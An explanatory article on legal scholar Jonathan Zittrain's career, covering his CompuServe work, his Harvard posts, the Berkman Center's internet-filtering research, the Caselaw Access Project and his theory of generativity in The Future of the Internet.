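# Jonathan Zittrain: career, internet scholarship and path to AI

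## Who is Jonathan Zittrain, and which posts has he held?

Jonathan Zittrain (born 1969) is an American legal scholar who studies who controls the internet and, increasingly, artificial intelligence. He is a professor at Harvard's schools of law, government and engineering, and directs the law school's library. He also leads the Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, a Harvard research center he co-founded in 1997. His best-known book, *The Future of the Internet and How to Stop It* (2008), warned that people were giving up open computers for devices their makers could lock down.

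His name now comes up in arguments about AI for much the same reason. In April 2026 he told Farrar, in *Harvard Law Professor Explains the AI Battle Between Tech and Government*, that companies building large language models, the systems behind chatbots, would probably borrow a defense from the social media platforms and argue that liability for everything a model produces would make it too expensive to run, depriving society of something useful. He thought this defense would be harder for them to make, because a platform can answer that its users wrote the offending words, while a model's output comes from the company itself. When writers complain about copying, the same companies generally reply that their models turn the training material into something new.

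Zittrain's older subject is internet governance, meaning the rules, technical standards, and public and private institutions that determine how the internet runs and what people may do on it. It includes statutes as well as ICANN, the nonprofit corporation that manages policy on domain names. Cyberlaw is the law of online activity, but in The Harvard Gazette's *Laying down the law* (2000), Zittrain extended the term to anything that encourages some online behavior and prevents other behavior. He said the constraint lies, more often than not, in the network's technical architecture, which software engineers design out of public view. He thought the American policy of leaving the internet alone had worked well until then, but he expected "private sheriffs", whom users could not vote out, to fill the space government had left.

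### CompuServe and training

In sixth grade, Zittrain joined a CompuServe forum for owners of Texas Instruments computers, according to *Jonathan Zittrain '87 Defends Your Online Privacy* (2019), a profile in the magazine of his old school, Shady Side Academy. CompuServe was a closed online service that one company ran on its own machines. Subscribers gave a name, an address and a credit card, and could then read and post messages in forums on many subjects. It cost Zittrain six dollars an hour. When the bill grew too large, he became a system operator, or "sysop", moderating message boards and answering questions in exchange for free time online. The other members knew his name but not his age, and the forum's regulars were startled to find a teenager when they met him at an airport before a computer exposition in Chicago.

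In 1985, at 15, Zittrain became CompuServe's chief forum administrator, according to the Berkman Center's *Cyberlaw Expert Jonathan Zittrain Named Assistant Professor of Law*. He was still running the forum for the service's own sysops when he published *The Rise and Fall of Sysopdom* (1997), an article about the job. Much of it compares CompuServe with newsgroups, the internet's public discussion boards. Thousands of computers passed copies of each newsgroup message among themselves, so nobody could easily delete a message or keep a troublemaker out. Order depended on people caring what the regulars thought of them, and it collapsed when large numbers of newcomers and advertisers arrived who did not care. CompuServe kept each forum's messages in one place, so a sysop could erase, retitle or move a message, or lock a subscriber out of the forum.

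Most sysops worked for little or no pay, and the company seldom told them how to run their forums. Some disappeared for months, while others published rules, issued formal warnings and locked members out after a set number of warnings. Zittrain conceded that the power had corrupted a few sysops, but he thought the rest were held in check because members could leave for another forum and no sysop wanted to run an empty one. Zittrain was a sysop himself, so he had an interest in defending the role.

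Zittrain worried about legal liability. A New York court had held Prodigy, a rival service, responsible for a member's defamatory post, partly because its sysop had exercised control over other messages. That gave sysops a reason to moderate as little as possible. In 1996 Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act in response, under which an online service does not count as the publisher of what someone else wrote. A federal court then read the section so broadly that it protected America Online even if the company knew a post was false and could easily have removed it. Zittrain called the immunity a poor fit. He suggested that sysops should be liable for sheer indifference to an obvious problem and for little else, under clear standards that an amateur could meet in every state. He feared that without a rule like this, only companies able to absorb legal costs would keep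 running online forums.

Zittrain earned a bachelor's degree in cognitive science and artificial intelligence at Yale in 1991. In 1995 he received a law degree from Harvard Law School and a master's in public administration from Harvard's Kennedy School of Government. He wrote a column for *Computer Shopper* magazine from 1986 to 1990 and, while in college, set up an electronic information service for the lawyers of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. According to the Berkman Center, he also worked for the State Department and on the staff of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence. After Harvard he clerked for Judge Stephen F. Williams of the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit, which hears many of the challenges to federal regulators.

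### Academic posts

Zittrain began teaching at Harvard Law School in 1997 as a lecturer, while serving as the new Berkman Center's first executive director. His courses covered internet governance, electronic privacy, cryptography and the control of digital property. He became an assistant professor on July 1, 2000, and stepped down as executive director that year, but stayed on as a faculty co-director. In February 2001 he became the Berkman Assistant Professor, a post in entrepreneurial legal studies, according to Harvard Law School's *Zittrain named Berkman Assistant Professor* (2001).

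In April 2005 Oxford elected him to a new chair. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Jonathan Zittrain elected to Professorship of Internet Governance and Regulation* (2005) announced that he would be its first holder, starting that autumn. The internet centers at Oxford and Harvard began a research and teaching partnership in the 2005–06 academic year, built around his election, and he divided his time between them. CircleID's *Jonathan Zittrain*, an author biography from 2008, lists him as a visiting professor at Harvard Law School before he had tenure there. He also taught as a visitor at Stanford Law School in 2007 and at New York University School of Law in the spring of 2008.

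Harvard Law School announced in June 2008 that Zittrain had accepted a tenured professorship. He told The Harvard Crimson, in *Second Berkman Center Prof Wins Tenure*, that the Berkman Center had been crucial to the decision because it was expanding from a law school center to a university-wide one. Harvard Law School's *Jonathan L. Zittrain* also lists him as Professor of Public Policy at the Kennedy School from 2008 and Professor of Computer Science from 2010.

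It is less clear when he became George Bemis Professor of International Law, his present title at the law school. A biography from the federal Institute of Museum and Library Services gives 2008. But Harvard described him only as a professor at the law school in notices from 2010 and 2012, and used the Bemis title in its notice of a federal appointment in January 2017. Most likely, he received tenure in 2008 and the named chair later.

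Most of his duties are at the law school. When he joined the faculty in 2000, he began teaching first-year torts, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence, and a course on the internet and society. In the spring of 2024 he taught case studies in AI policy. He has also chaired the board of the Berkman Center, renamed the Berkman Klein Center in 2016, since July 1, 2014, succeeding William Fisher, who had held the post for 12 years. At the Kennedy School, which trains people for government, his field is science, technology and data.

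The computer science post is a joint appointment meant to connect the law and engineering faculties. In Harvard SEAS's *Law School's Zittrain to hold joint appointment with SEAS*, Cherry Murray, then dean of engineering, said that questions such as the privacy of medical records and the nature of digital identity needed both law and engineering. The law dean, Martha Minow, hoped for collaboration between the schools. Zittrain learned to code as a boy, but in The Harvard Crimson's *Fifteen Questions* (2023) he said that he had not really done it for quite a while. He thought lawyers who write about a technology need to know enough to see that it could have taken another form, because a rule that would eliminate the present version might still allow others. He did not think they always need a second degree, and said a three-day course might do for some subjects.

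### The law library and the Caselaw Access Project

On July 1, 2012, Zittrain became Harvard Law School's vice dean for library and information resources, replacing John Palfrey, who had left to head Phillips Academy. The school announced a one-year arrangement, after which it would review how it ran the library. Zittrain still holds the title. The vice dean sets strategy, chairs the library committee and represents the library to the faculty and the rest of the university. In 2012, Suzanne Wones took over daily operations as acting executive director.

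The library also houses the Library Innovation Lab, a group of librarians, lawyers and programmers that ran the Caselaw Access Project. The project put nearly seven million US court decisions online for anyone to read, copy or build on. These decisions are public documents, but for most of American history people could get them only in volumes sold by commercial publishers. The publishers added headnotes, short summaries of the legal points in a case, and claimed copyright in them, so anyone copying the decisions from those books had to remove the headnotes first.

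In *The Caselaw Access Project*, Adam Ziegler (2024), a lawyer who led the project for almost eight years, writes that Zittrain came up with the idea in about 2012 with Daniel Lewis and Nik Reed, the founders of a legal research startup called Ravel Law. The contract took until the second half of 2015 to complete. Harvard supplied the books and scanned them inside the library, while Ravel paid for the scanning and processing. In return, Ravel got exclusive commercial rights to the data until March 2024. The lawyers also planned for a possible sale of Ravel to a large publisher. Ravel had to offer free public access from the start and lodge its source code with a third party as security. If Ravel or any later owner stopped providing that access, all the data would become free immediately.

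That clause soon mattered, because LexisNexis, a big legal publisher, bought Ravel in June 2017. By Ziegler's account, LexisNexis did the minimum the contract required, and only when Harvard held it to the terms, so the lab built its own public site instead.

Staff gathered about 40,000 volumes, most of them from a depository half an hour away, and cut off the spines by machine. They scanned roughly 40 million pages, used software to convert the images to text, and blacked out the publishers' additions in every volume still under copyright. Then they sealed each book in a bag and sent it to a limestone mine in Kentucky.

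The site opened in October 2018 with nearly 6.5 million cases, as Fortune (2018) reported. Members of the public could read up to 500 full decisions a day, according to The Harvard Crimson (2018), while people at Harvard had no limit. The restrictions ended on schedule in March 2024.

Ziegler nearly turned down the job when he first heard the terms of the bargain, because it seemed absurd for Harvard to depend on a young company and accept limits on access in exchange. After a year of negotiation, he concluded that Harvard's librarians and collections made the project possible, but that its bureaucracy would have stopped it without an outside partner. The public still waited more than five years after the launch for unrestricted copies. Nobody corrected the scanned text of the opinions because so much effort went into removing headnotes, and scanning ended in 2018, so newer decisions have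 to come from other collections. Zittrain had doubts too. Harvard Law School's *Caselaw Access Project conference marks full release of digitized decisions* reports that he recalled at the conference thinking the project was not possible, even after Ravel had signed on.

### Outside roles

Zittrain was a trustee of the Internet Society from 2009 to 2012, according to Harvard Law School. The society is the umbrella organization for work on the internet's protocols, the shared technical rules that let computers exchange data. In 2011 he joined the board of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an advocacy group that campaigns and goes to court for civil liberties online. He is still on the board.

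His main service in government was at the Federal Communications Commission, the US regulator of telephone, broadcast and cable networks. Its chairman, Julius Genachowski, named him the agency's Distinguished Scholar in May 2011. From 2012 to 2014 he chaired its Open Internet Advisory Committee, which advised the commissioners but could not make rules. The committee's working groups studied subjects including mobile broadband and the economic effects of open-internet rules.

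In January 2017, President Barack Obama appointed Zittrain to the National Museum and Library Services Board. The board advises the Institute of Museum and Library Services on policy and on the national medals it awards to museums and libraries, according to Harvard Law School's *Zittrain appointed to the National Museum and Library Services Board*. Zittrain also belongs to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy think tank, as a nonresident scholar working on technology and international affairs. The Carnegie Endowment's *Jonathan Zittrain* lists among his work there a 2024 discussion of how to control AI agents, which are systems that take actions to pursue a goal with little or no human approval of each step.

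## How was the Berkman Center founded, and what did he do there?

The Berkman Center grew out of a seminar called Law, Technology and Society, which Harvard law professors Charles Nesson and Arthur Miller organized in 1994. Zittrain was one of its four students. In *Berkman@10*, the center's tenth-anniversary history, Dorothy Zinberg, a social scientist who attended, recalls that during one of the first lectures Nesson made a statement, looked up at a skinny student in the back row and asked, "That's right, Jonathan, isn't it?" She had never seen a Harvard professor look to a student for confirmation.

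### Names and gifts

Sources date the center to 1996, 1997 or 1998 because it had three names in those years. In 1996, a year after Zittrain graduated, he and Nesson set up the Center on Law and Technology in the corner of an office. It became the Center for Internet and Society in 1997, when the family of Jack Berkman, a broadcasting and cable entrepreneur who graduated from the law school in 1929, agreed to support it. Harvard announced the family's $5.4 million gift in March 1998 and renamed the center after them. The gift also endowed a professorship, according to the Berkman Center's *Berkman Gift of $5.4 Million to Support Professorship for Entrepreneurial Legal Studies*.

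In May 2008, Harvard turned the center from a law school project into a university-wide one. In July 2016 Michael Klein, a lawyer and businessman with a Harvard master's degree in law, gave $15 million, and the center added his name. His gift was then the largest from an individual to the law school's fundraising campaign. The ABA Journal's *Harvard Law School's Berkman Center gets new name after $15 million donation* reported that the money was partly meant to connect computer science and engineering with law and policy.

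Nesson was the center's first director and set its method of studying the internet by building things on it. Zittrain, the executive director, had the technical knowledge to do this. From January 1997 he taught the law school's Internet & Society course, and the following year he and Nesson worked with two students, Wendy Seltzer and Alexander Macgillivray, on "Rotisserie", a program for discussions among students in the course. Miller and another professor, William Fisher, taught the center's first online courses.

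Lawrence Lessig joined the law faculty in the summer of 1997 and became the first Berkman professor. He was then planning *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace*, which argues that software regulates what people do online much as law does. Zittrain holds a similar view of network architecture. John Palfrey, later the center's executive director, wrote that Lessig's ideas about regulation through code ran through all of their work on censorship.

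Berkeley's law school founded a center of this kind in 1995, before Harvard did, and Yale's started its Information Society Project in 1997. But Culture Digitally's *Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society* (2018) credits the Berkman Center with making law schools a main home of internet studies in the decade after 2000. By its tenth anniversary, the center had a full-time staff of 20, about 30 fellows a year and more than 100 students a year.

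### Testing what governments block

Governments that filter the web seldom publish a list of the sites they block. Zittrain and Benjamin Edelman, a student who entered the law school in 2002, tried to reconstruct these lists by requesting pages automatically, many thousands at a time. Earlier, researchers at the Soros Foundation had sent correspondents to various countries to try well-known pages by hand. Edelman had tested the filters sold to libraries and schools for a lawsuit over filtering in American public libraries.

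A page that opens in Massachusetts may not open in Saudi Arabia, so the researchers had to request each page through the network of the country they were studying. One way to do this from abroad is through a proxy server, a computer that fetches pages on someone else's behalf. A proxy in Saudi Arabia returns what a Saudi user would get. The researchers could then request the same page over an ordinary American connection and compare the results.

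Saudi Arabia was the easier case. Nearly all of its web traffic seemed to pass through one set of proxies run by a government office, the Internet Services Unit. The office let the researchers use them from May 14 to 27, 2002. Berkman computers ran day and night, according to Harvard Magazine's *Balkanizing the Web?* (2002). Anyone who requested a forbidden page got a notice that access was denied, so there was little doubt about which pages the office had blocked.

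The office had announced that it blocked pornography, along with pages about drugs, bombs, alcohol and gambling and pages insulting Islam or Saudi law. In *Documentation of Internet Filtering in Saudi Arabia*, Zittrain and Edelman found that it blocked a wider range of pages, including 67 about Christianity, 45 about Islam and 76 that the Yahoo directory classed as humor. The office also blocked translation sites and well-known proxies outside the country, which people could have used to get around the filter. Most news and education sites stayed open. An online swimsuit catalog and two pages of the humor magazine *The Onion* became available again during the test, which suggested that staff sometimes reviewed their decisions.

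China gave no such permission. From March 20 to May 6, 2002, the researchers used modems to make international calls to dial-up accounts with Chinese internet providers. After that, their modems could no longer connect to any provider they tried. In August they switched to open proxies in China, which anyone could use, and continued until November 12.

China's filter generally showed no notice, so a blocked site looked like one that was temporarily down. More than 50,000 sites failed to load at least once. In *Empirical Analysis of Internet Filtering in China*, Zittrain and Edelman therefore counted a site as blocked only if it failed on at least two occasions and from at least two places in China, but could be reached from the United States at the same times. That left 19,032 sites.

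| | Saudi Arabia | China |
|---|---|---|
| Period of testing (2002) | May 14–27 | March 20–November 12, with a gap |
| Addresses requested | 64,557 web pages | 204,012 websites |
| Blocked in all | 2,038 | 19,032 |
| Sexually explicit pages blocked | 685 of 795 (86.2%) | 101 of 752 (13.4%) |
| Other pages or sites blocked | 1,353 of 63,762 (2.1%) | 18,931 of 203,217 (9.3%) |

The researchers deliberately included addresses likely to be blocked, such as the top results of a Google search for "China freedom", so these percentages don't measure how much of the whole web each country blocked. They also counted individual pages in Saudi Arabia but whole sites in China. A fairer comparison uses the 49,586 sites they tested in both countries. Saudi Arabia blocked at least some content on 582 of them, while China blocked about 6,000. Saudi Arabia mostly blocked pornography, whereas China focused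 much more on news, politics and Taiwan.

The tests also showed how the Chinese system worked. Its oldest and most common method was to block traffic to a server's numerical address, which made everything on that server unreachable. This sometimes blocked MIT's main web server, although officials probably did not object to most of what was on it. From September 2002, the researchers saw more precise methods. Some filters searched pages for forbidden words and could temporarily cut off a user's internet access if they found one. Others sent people who asked for google.com to a different search engine.

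### The OpenNet Initiative

Two people at one university could not keep up such tests around the world. In April 2004, Harvard announced the OpenNet Initiative, a partnership with the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab and a research group at Cambridge. Oxford joined later. Zittrain led Harvard's part and said the project aimed to report on censorship and surveillance "in a rigorous, ongoing fashion", according to the Berkman Center's *Researchers Join Forces to Expose Net Censorship*. The project continued Harvard's earlier work, and its *Internet Filtering in Saudi Arabia in 2004* compares tests of roughly 60,000 addresses from 2002, 2003 and 2004.

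OpenNet added people inside the countries, who could run tests on local connections and explain the politics behind the results. In his preface to the project's first book, Palfrey writes that police or others had harassed or arrested members of the team in former Soviet countries, and that one had died in questionable circumstances. He gives much of the credit for the technical method to Nart Villeneuve of the Citizen Lab, who had worked out how to probe networks remotely.

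The project's first global survey found filtering in 25 of 41 countries. It drew on about 200,000 observations from 120 internet providers, according to OpenNet Initiative's *Survey of Government Internet Filtering Practices Indicates Increasing Internet Censorship* (2007). Some governments blocked a great deal and others very little. South Korea mainly blocked material about North Korea, and the team found no evidence of filtering in Egypt or Zimbabwe. Zittrain, by then at Oxford, particularly objected to filtering disguised as a network error, because under the rule of law citizens should know when their government is censoring them.

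The figure of 25 in 41 is not an estimate for the whole world, because the team picked countries where it could test safely and expected to learn most. This excluded North Korea and Cuba. The team also did little testing in North America and Western Europe, where private companies often did the filtering.

Zittrain edited three books from the OpenNet project with Palfrey, Ronald Deibert of Toronto and Rafal Rohozinski of Cambridge: *Access Denied* (2008), *Access Controlled* (2010) and *Access Contested* (2011). *Access Denied* examines, among other things, the role of American technology companies in censorship abroad. In its foreword, the political scientist Janice Stein writes that advocacy groups had long accused a handful of governments of blocking websites but had little evidence. OpenNet produced eleven country reports between 2003 and 2006, and two committees of the US Congress heard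 its findings on China. The partners stopped research under the OpenNet name in December 2014 but kept the reports and data online.

### Chilling Effects and StopBadware

Like governments, companies and private individuals can get material taken off the web. They can send a cease-and-desist letter, which threatens a lawsuit unless the recipient stops doing something. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a copyright owner can also send a takedown notice to the company hosting the material. The act protects a host from liability if it removes the material promptly, so hosts have good reason to comply even when the claim is weak.

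Chilling Effects, which went online in February 2002, published these demands with notes on the law so that recipients could see what their rights were. Wendy Seltzer created and led it, and Zittrain was a co-founder. In early 2007, Seltzer posted a YouTube clip of the National Football League's Super Bowl copyright warning, which she considered overreaching, and received two takedown notices for it.

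Google sent the archive the copyright notices it received. Their value became clear in October 2002, when Zittrain and Edelman compared the American, French and German versions of the search engine, using several thousand sites they thought likely to be controversial. *Localized Google search result exclusions* reports 113 sites that Google left out of its French results in whole or in part, 65 of which were also missing from the German results. Many carried neo-Nazi or white supremacist material that is illegal in those countries. Google's terms of service explained its copyright removals but did not mention removals at a government's request. Zittrain and Edelman asked Google for a full list, and it said it was considering the request.

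Google later began referring users to Chilling Effects when it had changed search results for a government. The archive was renamed Lumen in 2015, and researchers still use it to study takedown demands.

Zittrain and Palfrey founded StopBadware in 2006 to deal with software that harms the person who installs it, such as viruses and spyware. The Berkman Center and the Oxford Internet Institute were its academic homes. They wanted ordinary internet users to report what was happening on their machines, while experts did the analysis. StopBadware's best-known work was with Google. When Google found dangerous code on a site, it put a StopBadware warning in the search results and later scanned the site again to see if the owner had cleaned it.

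Zittrain hoped to make open computers safe enough that people would not give them up for locked ones. StopBadware's backers included Google, Lenovo and Sun Microsystems, all of which sold products or services that depended on people trusting their computers. It left Harvard in 2010 to become an independent nonprofit.

### Eldred v. Ashcroft

In 1998 Congress passed the Sonny Bono Copyright Term Extension Act, which lengthened copyright by 20 years, to the author's life plus 70 years for most new works. The extension also applied to works already under copyright. Eric Eldred, who put old books online for free, could not publish works that would otherwise have entered the public domain, so he sued.

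The Constitution lets Congress grant copyrights for "limited times" to encourage new work. Eldred's lawyers objected to extending existing copyrights, though not to a term of life plus 70 years as such. They argued that a longer term cannot encourage someone to write a book that is already written, and that a term Congress can keep extending is hardly limited. They also argued that the extension violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

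The Berkman Center prepared part of the Eldred case in public through Openlaw, a project started in 1999. Anyone online could help develop the arguments and contribute examples of how people used works in the public domain. Zittrain was co-counsel. Some accounts say he argued before the Supreme Court beside Lessig, but the Berkman Center's *Timeline* names only Lessig as arguing for Eldred on October 9, 2002.

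They lost 7–2 on January 15, 2003. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote for the majority that Congress had the power to extend existing copyrights along with future ones, and that doing so did not violate the First Amendment. Zittrain worried that Congress would hear the same arguments for another extension when the 20 years ran out. Congress did not pass one, and works from 1923 entered the American public domain in January 2019.

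### ICANN and the engineers

The center was involved with ICANN almost from the start. It ran a public meeting for the new corporation in November 1998 and a workshop the following January on who should be allowed to become a member. In July 1999 Zittrain testified about ICANN before a House subcommittee.

He came to criticize how it made decisions. He had similar objections to the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, and to the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN conference on internet policy held in 2003 and 2005. He was more hopeful about the Internet Engineering Task Force, a group of engineers that writes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can take part, and the group doesn't hold formal votes. David Clark, an MIT scientist who helped design the internet, described its creed in 1992 as "rough consensus and running code", meaning that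 a proposal should have broad support and work in practice.

Zittrain admitted that the engineers' approach was in some ways simple and naïve. It also has limits, since engineers can test whether a protocol works but not which of two companies should own a domain name. His other example was Wikipedia, where volunteers had to settle disputes about what was fair as well as what worked. In 2008 he wrote that its contributors had built a form of self-government with many features of the rule of law, without relying heavily on any outside authority.

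## What is generativity, and was The Future of the Internet right?

Generativity is Zittrain's word for a technology's capacity to produce unplanned change through contributions from a broad and unscreened public. A personal computer has a lot of it because anyone can write a program for one and pass it on to strangers, while a toaster has almost none. Zittrain set out the idea in a 2006 *Harvard Law Review* article, *The Generative Internet*, and expanded it into the 2008 book *The Future of the Internet and How to Stop It*. He expected malicious software to drive people from open computers to devices their makers controlled. Companies have since gained much of the control he described, but outsiders have written a vast number of programs for the devices he expected to stay closed.

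### The five criteria

The 2006 article lists four things that make a technology generative, and the book adds a fifth, transferability.

- Leverage is how much easier the technology makes a job. An operating system handles chores such as printing, so a programmer doesn't need to know how each printer works.
- Adaptability is how many uses it has beyond the original one. Paper made for writing can also wrap fish, while a plowshare does little except plow.
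- Ease of mastery is how readily ordinary people learn to use and change it. Small children fold paper airplanes, but few adults could modify a real one.
- Accessibility is how easily people can get the technology, along with the tools and information they need to build on it. High prices, regulation and secrecy all reduce it.
- Transferability is how easily one person's improvement reaches others, especially people who could not have made it themselves. A new program can spread to millions of computers in moments, but someone who invents a device with an electronics kit can share it only if others rewire their own kits by hand.

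In the book's *Chapter 4* (2008), Zittrain writes that a serious weakness in one of these usually makes a tool less generative overall. Lego bricks, for example, are easy to master and take any number of shapes, but they remain small piles of plastic. He also doesn't think generative tools are always better. A Swiss Army knife is ideal on a camping trip but a fairly poor knife at home.

He also distinguished generativity from free software, which anyone may run, study, change and share. Microsoft keeps the source code of Windows secret, but Windows is generative because outsiders can write programs that change almost anything a PC does. The TiVo, a digital video recorder, uses the free operating system Linux, but it is nearly impossible to run code on it that TiVo has not chosen.

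The book's *Introduction* (2008) compares two machines that Steve Jobs presented in San Francisco, the Apple II computer in 1977 and the iPhone in 2007. Zittrain admired the Apple II because it left room for surprises. He called the iPhone sterile because only Apple could add programs to it and Apple had disabled phones whose owners tampered with the software. He did not score either machine on his own five criteria. In *Dr. Generative*, law professors Grimmelmann and Ohm (2010) judged that the first iPhone did well on three of them. They thought the iPad, which had Apple's App Store from the start, did well on all five. The table also applies the criteria to the Apple II.

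| | Apple II | First iPhone | iPhone with App Store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage | High: it ran VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet | High: it made many online tasks easier | High |
| Adaptability | High: it took anyone's programs and had slots for new hardware | Low: it ran Apple's programs and web pages | High, within Apple's rules |
| Ease of mastery | Fair: it came assembled, but the owner faced a blinking cursor | High | High |
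| Accessibility | High: programmers needed no permission | Mixed: the price soon fell, but outsiders could not write programs for the phone itself | Fair: programmers had to register and win approval |
| Transferability | High: people sold and shared programs | Low: owners could not pass on changes | High for approved programs |

Accessibility is the hardest criterion to apply. Grimmelmann and Ohm judged the first iPhone accessible because Apple quickly cut its $599 price. But Zittrain marks the TiVo down on accessibility because it doesn't run outside code, and by that standard the first iPhone did well on only two criteria. The App Store then fixed most of the iPhone's weaknesses, but it didn't give programmers the freedom they had on the Apple II.

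### From open computers to tethered appliances

Zittrain begins his argument with the benefits of leaving a product unfinished. When sales of the Apple II took off in 1979, Apple did not know that the spreadsheet program VisiCalc was on the market. A company that studies its customers may never think of a program like that, because people used to adding machines don't know to ask for it. But if anyone can write software, someone who needs a program can make it.

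The internet's designers took the same approach. Its basic protocol moves data and makes few assumptions about what the data is for, so a programmer can launch a new service without permission from whoever owns the cables. Zittrain calls this the procrastination principle, because designers leave most problems for users to solve later. He credits it with helping the internet beat CompuServe and other closed services, which had to plan every feature themselves.

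The same openness lets in viruses and spyware. As long as people decide what runs on their computers, someone can trick them into running something dangerous. Zittrain argues that neither better patches nor switching from Windows to Mac would end this. Faster connections made the problem worse, since a criminal could use a hijacked PC to attack others or send spam.

Zittrain expected people to react by choosing safety. Schools, libraries, offices and cyber cafés were already locking down PCs, because the people using those machines did not own them. If the attacks got worse, ordinary owners would want the same protection, and regulators would speed up the change.

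The replacement he feared most was the tethered appliance, a device that its maker can keep changing or restricting after the sale but its owner cannot freely reprogram. His main examples were video recorders, game consoles and mobile phones. Their makers can add or remove features overnight, whereas an old toaster stayed the same after purchase.

A court can also order the maker to do it. TiVo sued EchoStar, a satellite television company, for copying its patented recorder, and won. In August 2006 the court gave EchoStar 30 days to disable recording in all but 192,708 of the infringing boxes its customers already had. Courts had long ordered the seizure of illegal goods from warehouses, but nobody went house to house collecting them from buyers. EchoStar could disable recorders in millions of homes by putting one update on its server. When Zittrain wrote *Chapter 5* (2008), the order was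 on hold during an appeal, and EchoStar had not disabled any recorders.

Tethers can also be used for surveillance. The FBI secretly ordered a carmaker to switch on the microphone of an in-car assistance system so agents could listen to the people inside. Zittrain thought most mobile phones allowed something similar.

Zittrain warned that better enforcement of the law, which some readers might welcome, would also put a regulator's mistakes into effect everywhere, and that deleting every copy of a document makes it hard to discuss later whether the deletion was right. His strongest argument concerned countries without the rule of law. His research on filtering had shown governments blocking websites at the network level, and people with open PCs could install software to get around the blocks. They could not do that on a device that accepts only its maker's code. Skype's partner in China had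 already agreed to censor terms such as "Dalai Lama" in text messages.

### His remedies

Zittrain was willing to accept some limits on openness. In the 2006 article he criticized advocates of network neutrality, the rule that internet providers should treat all traffic alike, for focusing on the network and taking the open PC for granted. He would let providers filter out some viruses if that kept people from abandoning their PCs.

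His main technical proposal was to divide one computer into two virtual machines. The "Green" one would hold tax returns, term papers and trusted programs. The "Red" one would be for experiments, with a reset button to return it to a safe state. He listed the proposal's weaknesses in *Chapter 7* (2008). People would want to move files from Red to Green, and a virus could come along with them. An infected Red machine could still attack other people's computers. Anyone able to decide which programs belonged on Green could probably make good decisions on an ordinary PC.

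He had more hope for cooperation among users. Wikipedia lets anyone edit an article but keeps every earlier version, so a volunteer can undo vandalism in a few clicks. Zittrain wanted PC owners to share responsibility in a similar way. A program called Herdict, part of the StopBadware project, would collect anonymous information from participating computers. Before installing a program, a person could see how many machines were running it, how long it had been around, whether experts used it and whether it seemed to cause crashes. Companies such as Microsoft already collected crash reports but did not let others study the data.

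He also saw a role for law. In *Chapter 8* (2008), he accepted that tethered appliances would remain and considered how to make them tolerable. He wrote that companies should at least state whether customers can take their photos and documents elsewhere, and that in some cases the law should guarantee that they can. He also wanted the neutrality debate to cover platforms as well as networks, since a company that controls a device can shut out competitors just as an internet provider can.

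### Critics and supporters

The Internet Governance Project's *Zittrain's Future of the Internet Reviewed* (2008) praises him for admitting that bad code comes with an open architecture and is not just Microsoft's fault. But it calls generativity an outcome, not a design property. If that is right, engineers cannot simply build it in. Zittrain had already conceded part of this when he wrote that a system's generativity depends on how its users behave as well as on its design. This dependence on users makes generativity harder to measure and to write into a rule.

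Grimmelmann and Ohm questioned how generativity could be measured. They considered it the best available account of what makes the internet special, but noted that the five criteria hardly appear in the book after the chapter that introduces them. They also argued that no system is generative at every level for everyone. Earlier hobby computers came as kits, and the Apple II succeeded partly because Apple did the soldering and fixed the circuits in place. Owners lost some freedom over the hardware, but many more people could write software. Wikipedia also reverts edits and blocks some users, which raises the question of why its control is acceptable and Apple's is not.

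Zittrain accepted that some limits were necessary, but he gave no general test for choosing them. Grimmelmann and Ohm suggested one in a footnote. A company that requires its approval for every program in advance breaks the procrastination principle, because it decides before anyone has tried the program. Removing a harmful program later hinders experimentation less. This is a good reason to treat Apple's store differently from Wikipedia, where edits normally appear before other people judge them.

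They also thought Zittrain had confused two problems, a device being tethered to its maker and a device being closed to outside programs. A PC that updates itself is tethered but still open, whereas an early GPS unit was closed but not tethered. If a company deletes a book from someone's device, it harms free expression, and the harm would be just as serious on a very generative machine.

Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, did not see users fleeing to closed systems. Zittrain had anticipated this doubt in his book. He wrote that people who trusted the internet's momentum underestimated what fear would do after a really damaging attack, but his argument depended on an attack that had not happened.

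The law professor Ann Bartow found the book's argument paradoxical because it called for regulating the internet in order to keep it unregulated. Zittrain had already accepted some regulation in 2006, when he wrote that resisting nearly all new regulation was no longer realistic and that people who cared about openness should help design the limits before someone else imposed worse ones.

Other critics thought he had set up a false choice. The Technology Liberation Front, a libertarian technology blog, argued that people could enjoy iPhones and TiVos alongside open devices and networks. David Post, another law professor, considered a world of half appliances and half PCs generative in its own right. InformationWeek's *A Bleak Vision For Orwell's Internet* said Zittrain had missed a movement toward openness in phones and online platforms. Zittrain had written that appliances were good as long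 as PCs stayed central enough to compete with them. He disagreed with these critics about whether that balance would last. David Clark and Susan Crawford, a law professor, supported Zittrain.

### The forecast since 2008

The Future of the Internet contains both predictions and warnings about what could happen. In the introduction, Zittrain stated flatly that the future is one of sterile appliances tethered to a network of control. He claimed that ordinary users would demand lockdown if security worsened. He found it hard to imagine the PC dying out, and he presented remote censorship and surveillance mostly as powers that companies and governments would acquire.

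The flat prediction failed almost at once. The first iPhone went on sale on June 29, 2007, and Apple opened it to outside programs through the App Store on July 11, 2008. By January 2010, Grimmelmann and Ohm reported, people had downloaded more than three billion apps. Zittrain had added a parenthesis to the book about a promised kit for programmers. In May 2008, in the essay *The Future of the Internet* (2008), published with a response by Reed Hundt, he changed "sterile" to "sterile or contingently generative", the second term meaning devices that run outside code only with the maker's permission. He had therefore seen the change coming two months before the store opened, though not when he wrote most of the book.

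Stanford CIS (2008) joked about the dangers of writing futurist technology books, but noted that programmers could still distribute their work only through Apple's store. The book's warnings about that kind of control have held up much better. Apple became a gatekeeper whose permission is needed before software can reach users. It rejected a dictionary that included swear words, as well as an app by the political cartoonist Mark Fiore, who then won a Pulitzer Prize. After Apple kept out Google Voice, a calling service, the Federal Communications Commission opened an inquiry. Apple also confirmed that it could disable apps already on people's phones.

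Zittrain had warned that electronic books could be altered after they were sold. In July 2009 Amazon deleted copies of George Orwell's *1984* and *Animal Farm* from customers' Kindles. His Harvard Law School article *The Internet Is Closing*, written after the App Store opened, cited approved iPhone apps that had later vanished and the removal of Scrabulous, a popular word game, from Facebook.

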